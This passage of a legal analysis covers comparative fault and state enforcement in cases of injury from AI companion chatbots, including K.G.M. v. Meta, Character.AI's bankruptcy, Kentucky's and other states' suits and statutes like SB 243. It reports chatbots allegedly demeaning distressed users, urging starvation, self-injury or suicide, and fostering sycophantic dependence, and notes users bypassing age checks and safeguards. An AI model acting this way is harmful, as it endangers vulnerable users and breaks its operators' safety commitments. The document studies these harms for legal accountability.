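Daly's latch did not cause his crash but allegedly made a survivable crash fatal. The invented case is similar, because the user's requests started the cruelty and the app's failure to stop made the result worse. Florida has twice changed its law on cases where a defect worsens an injury. In *D'Amario v. Ford* (2001), its Supreme Court generally kept jurors in such cases from considering who had caused the original crash. Under that rule, the user could have argued that the earlier requests were irrelevant. The legislature rejected *D'Amario* in 2011. According to a note in the Florida Legislature's *2025 Florida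 Statutes* (2025), it found that the rule led to unfair results and that fault in product cases should be divided among everyone responsible.

### How jurors choose the percentages

The court in *Daly* suggested a form that takes jurors through the decision in order. They first decide whether the defect helped cause the injury, then whether the claimant's own negligence did. If both did, they write down the claimant's percentage of fault. They then state the total damages as if the claimant had done nothing wrong, and the judge subtracts the claimant's share. Keeping the steps separate makes it harder for jurors to count the same conduct twice, by assigning a percentage for it and also lowering the total.

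The usual guide for setting each person's percentage of fault is section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000). It lists two factors. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is how strongly that conduct was connected to the injury. The comments add details such as each person's abilities and disabilities and when each person acted.

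Suppose the jurors in the invented case assign 60% of the fault to the app company, 15% to the model supplier and 25% to the user. The user knew that asking for harsher scenes produced harsher replies, but had no reason to expect the cruelty to continue after a plain report of depression. The company controlled the persona, the memory and the response to that report, and its app sent the demeaning reply shortly before the injury. The supplier never dealt with the user, but the replay showed that its model contributed to the problem. The supplier's 15% share is unrelated to the 15% rate in the replay. Another reasonable jury could assign 10% or 40% to the user.

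Jurors may also be biased in favor of companies. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car and killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Jurors with the same tendency would assign too little fault to a chatbot company when the user had also done something wrong. But the driver in those stories had helped kill someone else, while a chatbot user is often the victim, so jurors may be more sympathetic to the user. Similar experiments about chatbot users and AI companies are hard to find.

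### Young or ill users and their parents

Jurors compare a child's conduct with that of other children, not adults, and many states treat the youngest children, often those under five, as incapable of negligence. Courts apply the adult standard when a child does something dangerous that normally only adults do, such as driving a car. A company might argue that sexual or violent role play falls under this exception, but the exception exists mainly to protect other people from dangers such as a child driver.

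When mentally ill adults injure someone else, courts usually hold them to the same standard of care as anyone else, because the victim should not have to pay for the illness. This reason mostly doesn't apply when the ill person is the one hurt. Some courts, including New Jersey's, then require only the care that the person could manage. Even a court that applies the ordinary standard can let jurors consider the illness when they set each party's percentage of fault, since the Restatement's comments mention disabilities.

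If the 19-year-old became depressed in the third month, for instance, jurors could hold the user fully responsible for requests made in the first two months and less responsible for later ones. The company would answer that it did not know about the depression until the final night. Its lack of knowledge is a good reason to reduce its blame for the third and fourth months, but it does not make the user any more able to stop.

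Parents' carelessness does not count as the child's own fault, but a company can still try to make the parents pay part of the damages. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager injured in a motorcycle race sued the organizers, and California's Supreme Court let an organizer bring a claim against the teenager's parents for supervising him badly. A family that wins against a chatbot company could therefore have to pay some of the money back.

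In Florida, jurors can assign a share of the fault to parents even if the law prevents the child from suing them, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Y.H. Investments v. Godales* (1997). If the loss were $1,000,000 and the parents' share were 10%, the child would lose $100,000, because nobody else would owe that part.

When parents sue over a child's death, their own carelessness and the child's usually reduce what they recover. The Texas statute defines "claimant" to include the person who died and anyone who could sue over the death. If a court added 30% for the child to 25% for the parents, the family would bear more than half the fault and recover nothing. It would therefore help parents to keep evidence that they took a phone away or set up controls.

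### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She started using it at six, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta shows that the jurors also found the company had failed to warn about a danger to minors that it knew or should have known users would not recognize.

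The jury set Kaley's compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). The jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. It awarded $2.1 million of that against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube's owner, Google, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google.

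The *Verdict Form* on damages had lines only for Meta and YouTube, whose shares had to total 100%, so the jurors could not assign any fault to Kaley or her mother. It also omitted TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. The form gives no reason for these omissions. The companies may have decided that blaming someone who was six at the start would annoy the jury. If the form had included Kaley and the jurors had given her 20%, she would have lost $600,000 of the $3 million.

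A company can still use a plaintiff's family life to argue that something else caused the harm. Before the next trials over social media addiction, the companies and the teenagers suing them disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence can hurt a plaintiff more than dividing the fault would, because jurors who decide that home life caused all of the harm award no damages.

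The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Chatbot plaintiffs should be careful about relying on *K.G.M.* even if it survives the appeal. Kaley's lawyers attacked features such as autoplay, which runs whether or not the user asks for anything. The 19-year-old in the invented case was an adult who repeatedly asked for cruelty, so a defendant would almost certainly want the jury to assign the user part of the fault.

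### Charging whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

Under Section 8, jurors look back at what each person did. Many economists and some legal scholars would rather ask who could have prevented the injury at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), law professor Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on this "cheapest cost avoider," who has the best chance of reducing future losses.

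The company can usually prevent harm from a chatbot at a lower cost than its users can. For a hypothetical app with a million users and 40 serious injuries a year, the company could prevent half of those injuries with a check that costs $7 million a year, or $7 per user. For users to prevent the same 20 injuries, everyone might have to learn about sycophancy, take regular breaks and review the app's saved notes. If each user would pay $30 a year to avoid that trouble, the total cost would be $30 million. The company can also see which patterns lead to trouble across all conversations, while users see only their own.

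The answer changes when a user deliberately defeats a safeguard. The user can prevent that harm by leaving the safeguard alone, while the company might spend millions blocking one method after another. The argument for holding the cheapest preventer liable therefore favors the company in these cases, though it favors a user who only drifts into harsher role play.

One objection is that users also need a reason to be careful, and a user who noticed the chatbot getting worse would have less financial reason to stop if the company always paid the whole loss. The majority in *Daly* also considered fairness. A manufacturer spreads the cost of damages through its prices, and the majority saw no reason for other people to bear the part of a loss caused by the injured person's own fault.

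The fairness argument is stronger than the incentive argument. Hardly anyone risks hospitalization because a court might award them money years later, and a person in the middle of a delusion isn't thinking about damages rules. The prospect of a smaller award might deter someone calmly deciding whether to bypass a safeguard, but the danger itself already gives that person a stronger reason to stop.

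Reducing awards can also weaken the company's reason to be careful. The hypothetical check prevents injuries worth $10 million a year. Suppose every injured user sues and the company bears the check's full $7 million cost. The company then saves money by installing the check only if jurors put an average of less than 30% of the fault on users. If the average is 25%, the check saves the company $7.5 million in damages. If the average is 35%, it saves only $6.5 million, so the company does better without it, even though the check prevents more harm than it costs.

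The majority in *Daly* called this worry "more shadow than substance," reasoning that a manufacturer can't count on the injured person being careless, because many injured people are innocent and recover full damages. This reasoning is convincing for door latches. But a chatbot company has a complete record of what each user typed and can probably find something provocative in most long conversations, so the average reduction in damages could be larger than for cars.

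Fairness is another argument for protecting vulnerable users. Lonely or ill people may be more likely to seek out a companion app, keep escalating the conversation and have trouble leaving. A rule that counts each of these as the user's fault reduces damages most for the people the product affects most. In *Greenman*, the 1963 power tool case, California's Supreme Court said that strict liability exists to protect people who are "powerless to protect themselves."

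But not every distressed adult is powerless, and many would resent a court that assumed they were. Companies that had to pay full damages to every ill user who was harmed might also try to keep ill people off their apps. The fairest approach is probably to count a choice against users only if they could have understood the danger at the time and acted to avoid it. In the invented case, some of the early requests for cruelty would count against the user, but the report of depression would not.

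### The invented case in three states

California uses pure comparative fault, so a claimant who is partly at fault can recover the loss minus their own share. Texas bars recovery by a claimant who is more than 50% at fault, and Florida adopted the same limit in 2023. Florida's statute applies the limit to "negligence actions" but defines that term to include strict liability, so a user cannot avoid the limit by bringing only a product claim.

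The table applies these rules to the $1,000,000 loss. In the second row, the jurors put 55% of the fault on the user, perhaps because the user had clicked past several clear warnings from the app that it might stay cruel.

| Company / supplier / user | California | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 15% / 25% | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 35% / 10% / 55% | $450,000 | $0 | $0 |

A user found 50% at fault would recover $500,000 in all three states. At 51%, the user would recover $490,000 in California and nothing in Florida or Texas. No jury can measure fault to within one percentage point, so the result of a close case in those two states depends heavily on luck.

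That uncertainty also affects settlements. Suppose lawyers on both sides expect the user to prove a defect and think the user's share of fault is equally likely to be anything from 35% to 65%. In California, the average award would be $500,000. In Florida or Texas, the user would have an even chance of recovering nothing, and awards would otherwise average $575,000. The claim would therefore be worth about $287,500 there before legal costs, a little over half its value in California.

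Companies will want courts to apply the law of states like Texas. If the jury in the suit by Shamblin's parents found him mostly at fault, for example, they could still recover some damages under California law but none under Texas law.

### When the app company cannot pay

The first split gives the user $750,000, of which the company owes $600,000 and the supplier $150,000. If the company is insolvent and pays nothing, state law determines whether the supplier or the user bears the unpaid $600,000.

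Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. The state abolished joint and several liability in 2006, including for strict product liability, according to the law firm Rumberger's guide, *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*. The supplier therefore pays $150,000, and the user does not receive the rest. If *Garcia* had gone to trial and the family had won, Google would have owed only the percentage that the jury assigned to it.

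A user in Texas would also collect $150,000, but under Texas law a defendant with more than 50% of the responsibility can owe the claimant's whole recoverable award. That exception does not apply to the supplier here, because the insolvent company has the 60% share. If the shares were reversed, with the supplier at 60% and the company at 15%, the user could collect the full $750,000 from the supplier.

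In a California negligence case, defendants remain jointly liable for economic loss, but under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, each owes only its own share of non-economic loss. The user's economic loss is $400,000. Subtracting the user's 25% share of fault leaves $300,000, all of which the supplier must pay. The supplier also owes 15% of the $600,000 in non-economic loss, or $90,000, for a total of $390,000.

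Strict liability could further increase the damages a supplier owes. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), a California Court of Appeal case, Shawn Wimberly was seriously injured when the fork of his mountain bike broke. A Taiwanese manufacturer had welded the fork badly, and Derby had distributed the bike. The jury awarded Wimberly $105,168 for economic loss and $300,000 for non-economic loss. Derby wanted jurors to divide the fault among the companies involved, which could have freed it from paying the $300,000. The court refused because strict liability makes every company in a product's chain of distribution responsible for the whole injury. After the court subtracted the $135,000 that the manufacturer had already paid in a settlement, Derby owed $270,168.

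If *Wimberly* covers the hypothetical case, the supplier owes all $750,000. It could then try to recover $600,000 from the app company, but that company has no money.

| Law that applies | Supplier pays | User goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Florida or Texas | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| California, negligence | $390,000 | $360,000 |
| California, strict liability under *Wimberly* | $750,000 | $0 |

The supplier can object to the last row on the grounds that Wimberly had done nothing wrong and that the court stressed the defective fork was the only cause of his injuries. But *Daly* already reduces the award by 25% for the user's fault, and the same fault is a poor reason to let the supplier pay even less.

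The better argument is that the model and the app are separate products. In *Wilgenbusch v. Metalclad Insulation LLC*, the California Court of Appeal explained that Proposition 51 still divides non-economic damages when several different products injure someone, as can happen with asbestos. The user will say that a language model inside a companion app is a component, like the steering tube in Wimberly's fork. Chase (2013), in *Looking for component part liability in defective products*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, notes that California considers component makers part of the finished product's chain of distribution. That favors the user if the component claim against the supplier succeeds. On these figures, $360,000 depends on whether the model and the app count as one product or two.

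Courts in other states have read their own statutes differently. Heald's *State Farm Insurance Cos. v. Premier Manufactured Systems, Inc* describes a 2007 Arizona case in which a leaking water filter caused $19,270.86 in damage. The parties agreed that 75% of the fault belonged to the seller of the filter's plastic canisters and 25% to the company that assembled the filter. The canister seller had gone out of business and had no insurance. The homeowner's insurer, State Farm, argued that the assembler should pay both shares, but Arizona's Supreme Court limited it to 25%, or about $4,800. The court distinguished *Wimberly* because Arizona's legislature had defined "fault" to include strict liability, while California's law left the word undefined.

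A wrongdoer who cannot be found can reduce the user's recovery, just as an insolvent company can. Suppose an untraceable stranger wrote the cruel persona, the app company is solvent, and jurors move 20 percentage points of the fault from the company to the stranger. A Florida user would then collect $550,000 instead of $750,000. In a California negligence case, the user would still collect the $300,000 in economic damages, plus 55% of the non-economic loss, for a total of $630,000. Companies in Florida therefore have a good reason to blame people who are not part of the lawsuit.

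### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies is still running its app under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The lawsuits were only part of its financial problems. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company owed more than $50 million and had cited high development costs.

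Many of the families who had sued were already close to being paid. In July 2026, a California probate court approved a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, according to one plaintiff's court filing that Moen describes. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before the bankruptcy filing. Google was also a defendant in those cases, but the settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money came from Google.

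Users who were not part of that settlement are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and injured people are usually paid after lenders with collateral and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy. The pause normally does not protect other defendants. Someone with a new claim over Character.AI might therefore focus on Google, and the rules on joint liability would determine how much Google had to pay.

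Character.ai held an auction in December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain of its legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the larger bid included $24.7 million in cash and that state regulators were resisting the sale. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

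The bids total about $52 million and may not cover the debt, which is more than $50 million. Part of the larger bid is not cash, and the fees in a Chapter 11 case can be high. Claims that no court has valued yet, such as those of injured users, could also add to the debt.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people harmed before the sale generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and cannot sue the new owner. The new owner would still be liable for harm it causes by operating the app after the sale. There may be an exception for people who never learned of the sale in time to object. In 2016, a federal appeals court let drivers with claims over defective ignition switches sue the new General Motors because the old company had known about the defect and had not properly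 notified them before its bankruptcy sale. A Character.AI user who does not yet connect an injury with the app could make a similar argument.

The sale could also affect the evidence. The new owner will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to those minors' records. Families who may need a child's chat log should ask the bankruptcy court to order its preservation before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December 2026.

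## Enforcement and new statutes in the United States

A state that sues a chatbot company can usually avoid dividing fault between the company and the user, because its case concerns how the company treated the public rather than who caused a particular injury. At least ten states had sued OpenAI by late October 2026, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies. Legislatures have also begun to pass laws imposing duties on companion apps, and a few of these laws affect what a company can say about the user in a private suit.

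### Deceptive and unfair practices

Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and many follow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If a company advertises that its chatbot never demeans people in distress, and the chatbot often does, the advertisement is false regardless of what those people typed beforehand. The state does not have to prove that the chatbot seriously harmed anyone.

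Comparative fault has little role in a case seeking civil penalties, because it divides compensation for an injury and these penalties are not compensation. In Texas, for example, consumers who are more than 50% at fault cannot recover damages under the state's deceptive-practices act, but the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation under the same act without asking jurors to apportion fault.

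A company's better defense to a deception claim is that it never promised anything definite. Courts treat vague boasts as puffery, meaning claims that no reasonable buyer would rely on. "Safety is our priority" is probably puffery, while "children cannot open adult chats" is a factual claim that a state can test.

Unfairness claims make it easier for a company to blame the user. Under the federal act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A chatbot company can argue that users could have picked a gentler persona, switched off memory or closed the app.

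In 1984 the FTC considered a similar argument about International Harvester's tractors, which could spray fuel when a farmer loosened the cap on a hot engine. Farmers may have known that loosening the cap was bad practice, but the company had not told them how severe the consequences could be, so the Commission found that farmers could not reasonably have avoided the injuries. The 19-year-old in the invented case could likewise argue that the harm from the replies that followed the report of depression was not reasonably avoidable.

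A company can also act unfairly by giving some users the means to hurt other people. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a website that let customers create checks without properly confirming that they controlled the bank account, which made it easy for fraudsters to write bad checks. The account holders could not have prevented the fraud, just as Suzanne Adams could not have prevented what ChatGPT allegedly told her son.

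### Where the user's conduct returns

A state needs more than a few shocking transcripts to show that a practice was likely to injure people, because the company will say that the chatbot gives such replies only after a user pushes for them. The state can respond with rates, such as how often the chatbot demeaned users who had not asked for it. It can usually demand the company's records before it sues, whereas a private claimant has to wait for a court to order their disclosure.

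User conduct also affects what a company can honestly say about its tests. An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about safety, and a chatbot company's basis is usually a set of test conversations with simulated users. If these users are all designed to report distress plainly in the first few messages, a high pass rate is weak evidence of how the chatbot responds to people who mix distress with fiction for months. A company that advertises the pass rate without explaining this limitation could mislead the public even if the number is accurate.

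Companies can raise the same objection when outsiders do the testing. Kentucky's complaint relies partly on a *60 Minutes* investigation in which researchers entered a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message on Character.AI. A child would also enter a false age, so calling this test artificial is less convincing than it would be if a tester had spent hours coaxing a chatbot into one bad reply.

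Finally, the user matters to the remedies. A court that orders a company to change its chatbot has to decide whether adults may still ask for cruel fiction. Refunds depend on what users paid, so they can be small. If the app in the invented case charged $9.99 a month, as Character.AI's paid version does, a refund for four months would come to about $40. The same user would collect $750,000 under the verdict that put 25% of the fault on them. A state's suit can change the product for everyone, but it is a poor substitute for the injured person's own claim.

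### Kentucky v. Character Technologies

Kentucky filed the first state suit over harm from a chatbot on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but not Google. Its five counts cover unfair and deceptive practices, the collection of children's data, a new state data law, privacy and unjust enrichment. Although the state repeatedly calls the app defective, none of the counts is a product liability claim, so Kentucky does not have to establish that the app is a product.

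For its deception claim, Kentucky compares the company's assurances with the chatbot's behavior. Character Technologies said on its website in 2024 that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others." Shazeer had said the year before that the app would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. Kentucky also cites a list of content the company said it would not allow, including abuse, harassment, bullying and the glorification of self-harm. The list is weaker evidence than the website statement because it also covers matters such as buying illegal drugs and looks like a set of rules for users. The company can therefore argue that it was not guaranteeing how the chatbot would reply.

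Kentucky initially had to black out the messages it relied on, because a confidentiality agreement covered company records. The attorney general filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several of the alleged exchanges, all from 2025. One chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and told them to starve themselves. Another encouraged someone who was considering self-injury. In March, a user complained to the company's help center that a chatbot had called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and urged them toward suicide. The company sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

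Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. The user might have asked for an insulting character or for comfort. In a private suit, that difference could change the award by hundreds of thousands of dollars. It matters much less to Kentucky's deception claim, because a reader of the company's assurances would not have expected a chatbot to encourage self-injury in either case. The context still matters for judging how common such replies were. The company had more than 20 million monthly users, so a handful of messages shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often they did.

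The timing helps the state's case because the alleged messages came after Character Technologies had announced new safety measures, first on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued, and again that December. In March 2025 the company also began showing parents how long their children spent with each character, but not what the characters wrote. According to the complaint, a child could avoid even this by changing the email address on the account. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the reported behavior and could not. That may mean that later safeguards work, but one reporter's attempt is weak evidence, and it does not show how the app behaved in 2025.

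Kentucky also anticipates the argument that users supplied the harmful content. It says the replies came from the company's own system, "not from a user's independent expression," and so fall outside Section 230. It quotes Shazeer, a founder of the company, saying its approach was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want." That remark will make it hard for him to call a particular use unforeseeable, though he was talking about experimentation in general.

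On one point, the state has more to prove under Kentucky's law than under the federal act. Kentucky defines "unfair" as unconscionable, which suggests something worse than conduct whose harm outweighs its benefits. The attorney general has pleaded that the company's conduct meets this standard, particularly toward children.

Kentucky is seeking a court order changing the company's practices, the return of its profits and $2,000 for each willful violation. According to the states' later filing in the bankruptcy court, Kentucky's complaint cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the country's population. If it also had 1.3% of the accounts with a declared age under 18, one violation for each of those roughly 27,000 accounts would cost the company about $55 million,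 slightly more than all the bids in its bankruptcy auction. A judge could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one violation, and the state would still have to prove that they were willful.

Character Technologies has said it prioritizes its users' safety, but it did not immediately respond to Horwitz's questions about the unredacted filing. Google told Horwitz it had no role in developing Character.AI's products.

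### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair practices and a public nuisance. It says OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and advertised it for health care, business and other serious matters without disclosing that it could be wrong. It also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features to release.

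The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory was on by default and that the chatbot used it to reinforce whatever a person had shared. If so, many users never chose to have the chatbot remember them. The company made that choice and left users to find the setting, which makes it harder to blame them for the personalization.

In another paragraph, Florida calls ChatGPT an "online service." OpenAI can quote that phrase in the California cases, where it argues that ChatGPT is not a product. The phrase doesn't weaken Florida's own case, because the state's consumer law covers services as well as goods.

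Florida faces a different problem because its own statute does not apply to claims "for personal injury or death." OpenAI can argue that allegations about suicides and mass shootings belong in private suits. Florida can respond that it seeks penalties and an order against misleading marketing, and mentions the deaths only as evidence of what the marketing concealed. That is a good response for the advertising claims. The nuisance claim is riskier because some courts refuse to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

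WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of causing behavioral addiction and cognitive harm, and that the company did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging suicide and delusions, helping with violence, and giving bad medical and tax advice. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Montana relies partly on a state privacy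 law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

In his private suit, Michael Lines has to show that the chatbot's sycophancy worsened his delusions and led to his suicide attempt. A state can instead argue that a company misled customers by selling a chatbot as trustworthy while training it in ways that made it agree with them. Under that argument, a user who eagerly accepted the flattery would be an example of the deception and would not share the blame for it.

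Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported that the state accuses the company of violating consumer-protection laws, alleging that its chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

Several of these states had first warned the industry. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. The list of signatories published by the Connecticut Attorney General includes Florida, Kentucky and five of the eight states that sued in October. The Kansas Attorney General warned in a separate letter that AI companies that had "misrepresented or exaggerated" their products' safety might be held accountable in Kansas. Penalties often depend on willfulness, and a company that received one of these letters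 cannot easily claim that nobody had raised the problem. The letters are weaker evidence of what a company knew before December 2025.

The state suits may produce conflicting decisions, because judges in at least ten states will consider nearly the same allegations. As of 25 October, Moen had found no substantive ruling in the state suits against OpenAI or Character Technologies.

### The Federal Trade Commission

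In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders asked how the companies develop characters, make money from engagement, test for harm before and after release, and enforce their own rules and age limits.

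The last question is useful for judging user fault. A company that blames a teenager for breaking its terms of use ought to know how often users break them and how it responds. If it almost never enforced a rule, breaking that rule is poor evidence of misuse.

These studies are slow; the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff didn't publish a report until September 2024. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* still described the federal work as inquiries, while state attorneys general had moved on to enforcement. The FTC's orders do not give injured users any new right to sue.

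### The states in Character.AI's bankruptcy

Two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, a large group of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their submission as a notice that reserved the states' right to object later. The states said they had been negotiating safety terms with the company but had not reached agreement before the bankruptcy filing.

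The states want any buyer to check ages with something better than a self-declared birthdate, limit minors' open-ended chats, remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and keep safeguards for users in crisis. They also want the buyer to be limited in training models on old conversations, and users to be able to delete their data before a sale. Character Technologies had already voluntarily removed open-ended chat for users under 18, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse this change.

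A child's false birthdate can matter even when nobody is dividing damages, because the buyer is to receive only adults' accounts. The states say the company probably recorded many children as adults between 2022 and 2025 because it did not check ages properly. The buyer could therefore receive those children's conversations, including what they wrote about their mental health.

The states also reserved the right to ask for a privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises a bankruptcy court on the sale of personal data. Bot Mutiny notes that this safeguard applies when a company has promised not to transfer its users' data, but Character.AI's policy allows such transfers.

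Bankruptcy does not necessarily stop Kentucky's suit. The automatic pause on litigation has an exception for governments enforcing public-safety and consumer laws, but not for injured users. Even under that exception, a state generally cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Some new statutes specify in advance part of what a company should do, instead of leaving it all for a court to decide in a lawsuit after an injury. The table compares these statutes with a California law about defenses and two bills in Congress.

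| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it | Effect on blaming the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Injured people | Gives them a claim for a broken duty, without mentioning user fault |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | The attorney general | Makes the user's fault largely irrelevant to penalties |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | Both due to take effect in January 2027 | The attorney general and consumers in Washington; injured users in Oregon | Add duties toward minors and people in crisis |
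| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Courts, in ordinary lawsuits | Removes one excuse but keeps comparative fault |
| AI LEAD Act | Apparently not enacted | Injured people and governments | Would make it harder to call a danger obvious to a minor |
| GUARD Act | Apparently not enacted | Governments | Would make it harder to rely on a child's false birthdate |

Under SB 243, a companion app may not operate in California without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. The company must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures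 to keep the chatbot from sending them sexually explicit images.

The word "knows" leaves a gap, because a company that never checks ages may be able to say it did not know a user was 14. If the child mentions being in eighth grade, however, the company has some knowledge of the child's age.

Anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The phrase "as a result of" means that claimants must still prove the violation caused their injury. The statute does not mention comparative fault or misuse. A company will probably ask courts to reduce actual damages by the user's share of fault, as in other injury cases. Claimants will respond that the legislature could have provided for a reduction and didn't. The $1,000 minimum should be harder to reduce because it does not depend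 on the size of the loss.

In the invented case, SB 243's rules for minors do not help the 19-year-old user, and its duty to refer applies to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which the user may not have mentioned. If the company had no protocol, the user has a good argument that it broke the law. If its protocol missed an ambiguous message, the company can argue that the law does not require a perfect protocol. The user would still have the product and negligence claims, because SB 243 leaves a company's other legal duties in place.

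A violation can also help a user prove negligence. California courts presume that a company was careless if it broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. The presumption applies only to the company's conduct, so jurors can still reduce the award for the user's own carelessness.

New York's law requires a similar effort to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. It is broader than California's in that the app must remind every user, not just known minors, that they are not talking to a human. The app must give this reminder at the start of an interaction, though not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Injured New Yorkers cannot sue under the law and have to rely on ordinary tort claims.

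Washington's 2026 law also covers some design choices that private plaintiffs challenge. For minors, it targets manipulative techniques for prolonging an emotional relationship, such as excessive praise meant to create attachment and messages that discourage breaks. This makes the company responsible for the technique even if the child enjoyed it. But the law is enforced through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets private claimants recover for injury to their business or property, not for personal injury. A hospitalized teenager might recover a subscription fee under the act but need a tort claim for other losses. Oregon's law creates its own right to sue and provides $1,000 for each violation.

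A company that meets these duties could still be liable, because courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence in the company's favor, not as a complete defense. In *Raine*, the referrals that OpenAI describes would probably satisfy a duty that required only referrals. SB 243's duty to have a protocol for preventing harmful content is more demanding and closer to what Adam Raine's parents allege was missing.

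### Removing the autonomy defense

When someone claims that AI harmed them, California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." In the invented case, neither the app company nor the supplier that developed the model could escape liability by saying that the model decided on its own to tell the user that nobody else wanted them.

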